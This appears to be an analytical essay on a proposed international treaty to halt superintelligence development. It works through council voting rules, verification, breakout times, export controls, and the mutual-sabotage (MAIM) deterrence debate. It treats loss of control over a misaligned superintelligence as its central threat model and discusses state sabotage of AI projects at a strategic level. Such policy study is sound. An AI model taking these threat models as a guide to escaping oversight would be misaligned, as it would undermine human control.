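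Fear of a secret project could also push governments to end the halt, whether or not alignment had been solved. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day have to compare the danger of such a project with the danger of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If inspectors became less able to find small clusters, a cautious government might decide to build it first because verification was weak, with little regard for the safety conditions.

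The veto that guards against ending the halt too early also makes a permanent halt more likely. Suppose two council members judge independently whether superintelligence has become safe to build. If it has, and each has a 70% chance of recognising this, they would agree to lift the halt only 49% of the time. If it is still dangerous, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, they would both make that mistake only 1% of the time.

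A larger council looks better on both counts. With 15 independent members who decide by majority, the same figures give a 95% chance of lifting the halt when it is safe and about a 0.003% chance of lifting it when it is not. In practice, members would read the same technical report and many would vote with their allies. If all 15 followed one report, the chance of a premature approval would be 10%, the same as with a single judge. More votes help only if members have separate evidence, so a council would gain more from several competing teams of experts than from extra seats.

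The agency version also has a loophole, because amending the treaty requires every member's acceptance but changing the training limits takes only a majority of the council members who vote. The quorum is ten, so six states could raise the limits at a poorly attended meeting. That would leave the treaty's general ban on superintelligence in place without the rules that make it enforceable.

Frequent votes also add risk. If a council has a 10% chance of a wrong approval at each vote and votes once a year for ten years, the chance of at least one wrong approval is about 65%, if the errors are independent. Both MIRI versions schedule a general review conference every three years, which would give fewer chances for a mistake but make members wait longer for a correct decision.

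States could reverse the default and let the halt expire unless they renewed it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a 25-year term, and its members made it permanent in 1995. With an expiry date, supporters of a halt would have to justify it again, which would address Bostrom's worry about a ban that continues from habit. But if renewal needed consensus, any one council member could end the halt by refusing. If two members each had an independent 10% chance of refusing at each three-yearly review, the halt would have only a 53% chance of surviving three reviews.

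Requiring a large majority either way would prevent one government from deciding alone. For example, the halt could continue unless two-thirds of a broad council voted to relax it one step, after publishing the evidence and the objections. Neither version includes such a rule. The rule would make the council say what evidence had persuaded it, though it would not settle whether superintelligence was safe.

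### A tool for oppression

A body that can find every large cluster of chips and monitor AI researchers could also help a government control its citizens. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the leading conferences draw about 70,000 attendees, few enough that states might track a significant share of them. Under the draft, officials would interview researchers who work near the forbidden areas about what they are doing. In a country without independent courts, the security services could use the same interviews to question a scientist about her politics.

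The halt would leave existing models in use, including some that governments could use for surveillance and propaganda. Officials would also know where all the large clusters were and who was using them. A ruling party might let the police have computing power and find technical reasons to refuse it to the opposition.

Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestrained race would concentrate power far more than a halt, which would give societies time to decide who should control a superintelligence. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear sites and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

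This reply is a strong answer to anyone who thinks that forgoing a halt would avoid concentrated power, but a weaker defence of this particular treaty. On MIRI's own view, a superintelligence built soon would probably be misaligned and so under nobody's control, which makes the risk of extinction, rather than dictatorship, the main reason to accept the treaty. The comparison also leaves out milder options, such as licensing frontier developers inside each country, which would concentrate less power than either a world council or a race. And existing surveillance shows that governments can do these things, but not that they do them without abuse.

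The draft has some safeguards. It limits surprise inspections to 20 a year in any one country, and both the inspected and the requesting government must approve the inspectors. It protects whistleblowers and their families from retaliation and cancels secrecy agreements that would silence them. It forbids members to use enforcement as a pretext for conquest or regime change. Scher and colleagues also suggest narrow legal powers, control by more than one country, and transparency.

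These protections mostly serve states. Only a member government can start the dispute procedure, in which the accused government must explain itself within five days. A researcher who loses her job because officials wrongly classified her work as forbidden would have no recourse to a court under the treaty. If the two council members agreed to misuse their powers, no other member could overrule them. The draft has no independent judges, no public register of decisions and no procedure for ordinary people harmed by the halt. Its designers could add all three at little risk to secrecy, since a court can hear sensitive evidence in private.

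### From a hotline to a treaty

MIRI does not expect governments to sign its draft straight away, so it suggests steps towards it. The United States and China would begin by promising not to use AI for attacks such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while each tracked the chips and research in its own territory. They would then open secure channels between senior officials, tell each other about their most dangerous systems and give notice of large training runs. After that, they would jointly test verification methods and negotiate limits on training, and other countries would join. Each step is useful even if the next one never happens, which makes it easier for governments to start.

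The United States and China have taken a small step toward cooperating on AI safety. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. They also agreed to a regular dialogue. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

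Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision that AI makes, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's report that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". This is a sensible aim and shows that both leaders will talk about control, but nobody could yet check whether they kept to the agreement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI as experts* reports that it appeared in no written statement, and Bessent did not say what counts as a major operation. The agreement also concerns how armies use AI, so it would not limit the training of any model.

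On his return, Trump said that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, but not if the regulations would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, also quotes him as saying that "whoever wins SI wins", using his government's term for AI. A president who believes this expects a very large gain from racing while the other side stops, and promises to stop are hardest to believe when that gain is large. Bessent argued that American laboratories must stay at the frontier because their models are the best defence against attacks by Chinese models.

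At the Shenzhen summit, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not let anyone stifle it. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this with China's position. Xi wants international cooperation and a larger Chinese role in writing the rules, and says that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He also promotes open-source AI and has offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities. China is therefore friendlier to global institutions than the United States is, but it aims to spread AI rather than slow it. A later halt could not recall any capable models that Chinese companies had already published.

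Other disputes could end the talks before they reach AI limits. The two countries disagree about American controls on chip exports, and their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, who thinks easier deals on farm goods could build trust first. That trust might help, though farm deals are poor preparation for letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

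The United Nations has so far only studied and discussed AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI research, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both cover only civilian uses. The panel could one day help judge whether scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, a job the MIRI drafts assign to no one, but it can't order anyone to stop. The Security Council can impose binding measures, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. The United States and China are both permanent members, so the Council could not act against either.

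Public opinion is more favourable to restraint, at least in the United States. In a survey of 2,000 American adults commissioned in autumn 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% thought people should not develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never develop it, while 5% supported fast development without regulation. In a Gallup poll from the same year, 80% wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. These answers show that a politician could defend a slowdown. They are weaker evidence that voters would accept the consequences, such as a fall in the stock market or a Chinese lead, because people find it easy to favour safety in a survey. They also don't measure opinion in China, where the government does not have to win elections.

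On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay that warned about losing control of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, then called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, saying this "can't wait until 2027", according to VOA. Her party gained seats in the November midterms, but the president would have to negotiate any treaty and two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it.

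Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in a year at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The United States has cut back the summit's wider agenda and treats the event largely as a setting for that meeting, according to Patrick (2026) in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*. That suits a plan that starts with two countries and lets the others join later. On MIRI's path, a promise to tell each other about large training runs would be a natural next step, and a much smaller concession for both governments than a limit. None of the commitments their officials described in September or November includes such a promise.

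## What could deter or stop a violator

Other governments can respond to a forbidden AI project in three ways. They can withhold chips and chipmaking machines from it, punish the country responsible afterwards, or physically stop the project before it finishes, through sabotage or force.

Punishment afterwards is a weak deterrent, because a government that built a superintelligence might be too powerful for anyone to punish. Suppose success is worth 100 to that government, and others can impose a penalty only if the project fails. If the chance of success is 50%, a penalty of 100 is enough to deter it. At 80% the penalty has to be 400, and at 95% it has to be 1,900. Cutting the chance of success from 80% to 20% would reduce the necessary penalty from 400 to 25. Punishment therefore deters only if denial or prevention has already made success unlikely.

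### Breakout time

A violator's breakout time, from starting a forbidden project to completing it, depends mostly on how long its main training run takes. That is the computation required divided by the combined speed of the chips. In training, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would therefore reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, and a cluster of 10,000 would take about 290 days.

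Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would need, so 10^26 FLOP is only a benchmark. Experiments and failed runs would lengthen the project, while better algorithms would shorten it. The table assumes that the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year.

| H100s | Time for 10^26 FLOP now | Same capability after one year | After two years |
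|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 290 days | 96 days | 32 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 10 days | 3 days |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 1 day | 8 hours |

Detection, decision and response must together take less than the breakout time. Suppose intelligence officers take 60 days to notice a project, inspectors take 20 to confirm it, governments take 30 to agree on a response, and carrying it out takes 14. The total, 124 days, is short enough to stop a project with 10,000 chips today. It would be about three months too long for a project with 100,000 chips, or for one with 10,000 chips after two more years of improvement in algorithms.

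Governments could save time by agreeing on their response in advance. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets the head of its technical body immediately tighten the limits on training, chips and research for up to 30 days in an emergency. Making sanctions or sabotage equally automatic would be riskier, because a false alarm could start a conflict before anyone checked it.

### Monitored or dismantled chips

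The draft treaty would leave chips in use under inspection, so a government could expel the inspectors and start training the same day. Other countries would notice but have little time to act. A country with two million H100s could in theory perform 10^26 FLOP in about 35 hours. In practice it would take longer, because the chips would be spread over many sites and would have to be connected. But to guarantee other countries 290 days to respond before a violator reached 10^26 FLOP, the treaty would have to limit each country to 10,000 H100s, a tiny share of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips.

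Scher and colleagues chose not to require countries to dismantle their chips and chip factories, partly because they wanted a treaty that governments might accept. They are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce the treaty would be enough to stop rogue states. That is plausible for a country with few chips, but much less so for the United States or China.

Dismantling would lengthen breakout time, but it would also increase the reward for cheating. If every other country had destroyed its chips, a government with 10,000 hidden ones would have no competitor, and its rivals could not threaten to restart their own projects. As a compromise, countries could keep the chips but make them slow to convert to training, for example by allowing only slow connections between small groups of chips. If rewiring a site with 100,000 chips took three months, its breakout time would rise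 from 29 days to about four months.

### Export controls

Export controls can deny a violator the means to break the agreement without anyone having to detect a violation first. Under the draft treaty, members would apply them to countries outside the agreement. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but its aim is to stay ahead, not to get both countries to stop.

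Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (reported in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

On 16 November 2026 the US Department of Commerce issued a rule to close this gap, due to take effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies from China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s. That many chips could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in less than six weeks, but would need more than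 ten years to reach 10^26.

The rule counts data centres that share work as one, so a customer cannot avoid it by splitting a training run between them. It also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them out in this way, and it requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that officials will consider data-centre applications case by case, so the rule does not ban the rental business outright.

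How strictly officials will enforce the rule is uncertain. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was late to restrict exports to it. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. A government that hesitates to restrict trade for fear of damaging relations would probably hesitate longer over sabotage.

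Critics object that export controls push China to make its own chips. The controls give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia, and give researchers a reason to find methods that need less computation. As a made-up example, suppose controls halve China's computing power today but raise its annual growth from 40% to 60%. China would have less computing power than without controls for about five years, and more after that. On those figures, the controls would help during a short pause and backfire in a long halt. Cutting off chip supplies later would also have no effect on a self-sufficient China, although inspectors could still monitor its chip factories if it joined a treaty.

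### Sanctions and force

If denial fails, members would begin with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans under the draft treaty. They could then escalate by disrupting or slowing the project in other ways. Yudkowsky was blunter in 2023, writing that countries in such an agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

Sanctions are better suited to a country that is still gathering chips, which can take years, than to one a few weeks from finishing a training run. They may also work better on helpers than on the violator. A country that hosts a forbidden data centre may earn only rent from it, so a modest penalty could outweigh the gain. Under the November rule, the United States could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

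Whether force is worth the risk depends on how dangerous the attackers think the project is. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a suspicious site contains a forbidden project, a 25% chance that the finished system would cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that an attack would stop it. The attack would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by 7.5 percentage points. Leaders who put the chance of catastrophe at 95% would expect a reduction of 28.5 points, while those who put it at 2% would expect only 0.6. Attacking a nuclear power risks nuclear war, so a threat to do it is credible only from a government known to take the danger from superintelligence very seriously.

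### Mutual sabotage without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that threats of sabotage could restrain AI development even without a treaty. They called their theory mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would disable a rival's project before it produced a superintelligence.

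In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney breaks the theory into three claims and gives his own probability for each. He assumes the United States is the leader and China the rival, though the roles could be reversed.

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds a superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (60%).
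3. If that happens, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. The claims are also not independent, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

Whether China would expect to lose its power depends on the size of the American lead, not on who finishes first. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, estimate that China was only about six months behind in 2025, and think it could probably steal a leading model. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a short lead could grow quickly once AI systems do the research. If automated research were ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace.

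Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that any such moment will come. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no country would gain a complete advantage at once. The theory also works only if progress is neither too fast nor too slow. If progress is too fast, China may not notice in time, and if too slow, China can keep up and has no reason to attack.

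The claim that China would attack also depends on China having effective weapons. Possible attacks include hacking a training run, cutting cables, assassinating researchers, firing missiles at data centres and using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are currently easy targets because they have huge buildings, lax security and fragile supply chains.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project, because developers watch training closely and can restart from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11% of those it could have hit. Destroying 11% of a cluster of 100,000 H100s would lengthen its 29-day breakout time by less than four days. An attacker would have to destroy 92% of the chips to extend it to a year. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds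 of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

The United States could also deter the attack itself. Wildeford and Delaney point out that its 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can work even if nobody knows who did it. Anonymity protects the attacker from retaliation but makes the message less clear, because a company whose data centre burns down may not know that it has crossed a rival's red line, or which rival's.

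Delaney argues that the United States might give way, mainly because the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and because China might offer to stop its own development in return. But American leaders might think China was bluffing, or fear looking weak.

A violator might also have little to lose by carrying on. Hendrycks and Khoja quote RAND researchers who argue that a country loses about as much by halting a project voluntarily as by having it sabotaged. Suppose a project costs 10 and success is worth 100. If sabotage only makes the project fail, the sabotage has to work more than 90% of the time to deter the attempt. If it also does damage worth 50 elsewhere whenever it works, the threshold falls to 60%. MIRI similarly concludes that MAIM would probably have to threaten wider punishment, which carries a much higher risk of war.

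Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage can be useful even against a determined racer. The racer would have to spend money and time protecting its project, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. This is a good argument that sabotage could slow a race or make it safer, but it doesn't show that sabotage could make the racer stop.

### Red lines, hidden projects and early strikes

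A threat works best if its target knows what will trigger it. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors, as the trigger. MIRI objects that this trigger is too close to the danger, and that developers could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections leave months or years between automated research and superintelligence, enough time to respond. They also argue that a vague threat can deter. American generals have not specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the threshold. But a cyberattack that disables a power grid is rare and obvious. AI research happens every day, so a government would have to decide which day's research justified an attack.

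A state threatening sabotage would also have to know what was happening inside the other country's laboratories. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need a credible threat to get inspectors in, but cannot credibly threaten to enforce a limit it cannot yet monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with espionage and add inspections later. Espionage could work while security at AI companies is poor, but the companies are trying to improve it, partly to keep out thieves and terrorists.

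Better protection would also change which attacks states must threaten. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects were very resistant to cyberattack and sabotage, MAIM would depend on missile strikes alone and become dangerously unstable. Hidden, underground or widely dispersed data centres would have a similar effect. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore discourage protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

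Some RAND researchers recommend nearly the opposite. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI facilities so that a first strike would fail. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and want to avoid disrupting American technological progress. These measures could make war less likely, but they would make a halt harder to enforce. They address the risk of a foreign attack better than the risk that any superintelligence might escape control.

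Poor information creates pressure to strike early. Suppose a state thinks there is a 30% chance that a suspicious project is dangerous, and sabotage today would have an 80% chance of stopping it. In three months the state would know for certain whether the project is dangerous, but the project would be better protected and the chance of stopping it would fall to 40%. Waiting halves the chance of stopping a dangerous project, while acting now means a 70% chance of attacking a harmless one. Mazarr and his colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia.

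Hendrycks and Khoja accept that such fears could lead to war, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than their theory. They propose clear steps of escalation, regular talks and inspections to make the fears more manageable. They are right that governments might consider sabotage even without a theory about it. But a government that openly prepares for sabotage gives its rival another reason to hide its projects, which makes information about those projects worse.

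### What deterrence needs from an agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect MAIM to last indefinitely. They hope it would delay superintelligence for some years, until states could move to a more verifiable arrangement. MIRI would set the red line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which other countries can see long before a dangerous system exists.

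The table uses MIRI's seven conditions for successful deterrence. The middle column mostly follows MIRI's criticisms of MAIM, and the last column gives a rough judgement of how the draft treaty would change each condition.

| Condition | Threats of sabotage alone | The same threats with the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| A violator must cross the line before reaching the goal | Yes, but perhaps just before | Yes, and probably much earlier |
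| Others can see the crossing | Only through spying | Often at declared sites, less often at hidden ones |
| States can explain the line clearly | Partly | Yes for chips and computation, partly for research |
| The threatener has the means | Enough to delay | Enough to delay, plus joint control of chip supplies |
| The threatener has the will | Doubtful against a nuclear power | Stronger, but still doubtful against a nuclear power |
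| The threat outweighs the gain | Doubtful | Doubtful if the project is likely to succeed |
| The violator weighs costs and benefits | Usually | Usually |

Deterrence could support an agreement to halt development, but it is unlikely to replace one. Without agreed limits and inspectors, states would have to guess when to attack, and an attack would probably only delay the project. Delaney likewise thinks a stable standoff would depend on verification, because each side would otherwise be tempted to break out first.

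The agreement would also need deterrence. The states most afraid of superintelligence could use sabotage to penalize a violator without building superintelligence themselves.

### When the violator is an enforcer

Enforcement would be hardest against the United States or China, because each could block a council decision against itself. If either were the violator, the other would have to respond alone or with whatever allies it could find.

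A country that kept to the limits would have no quick and safe way to respond to a violator. If it rejoined the race, it would start behind, because the violator had already been training. Cutting off chip supplies would not affect chips already installed. Sanctions would hurt both economies and might not work before the training run finished. If the violator had two million H100s, an attack would have to disable 99.6% of them to make a 10^26 FLOP run take a year, and it would risk nuclear war.

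Enforcing the treaty against other countries looks much more feasible. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by a worried United States and China to persuade or suppress any other potential developer. Together the two could withhold chips and market access from a country that already had few chips. The treaty would therefore be hardest to enforce against the United States and China themselves, the countries most able to build a superintelligence.

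The main restraint on a great power would be limits it had accepted before it was tempted to leave the agreement. It could keep fewer chips, make them slow to connect for training, place some of them abroad, or give its rival a switch to shut them off. If the United States and China each had only 10,000 H100s that could be used together for training, and needed many months to connect more, each would have time to notice a breach by the other and respond. Both would have to give up much of the computing power their economies now use, or at least the ability to switch it quickly to training.

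No arrangement between the two would help if they decided to resume development together. Other nuclear states would then face the choice that MAIM describes. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.
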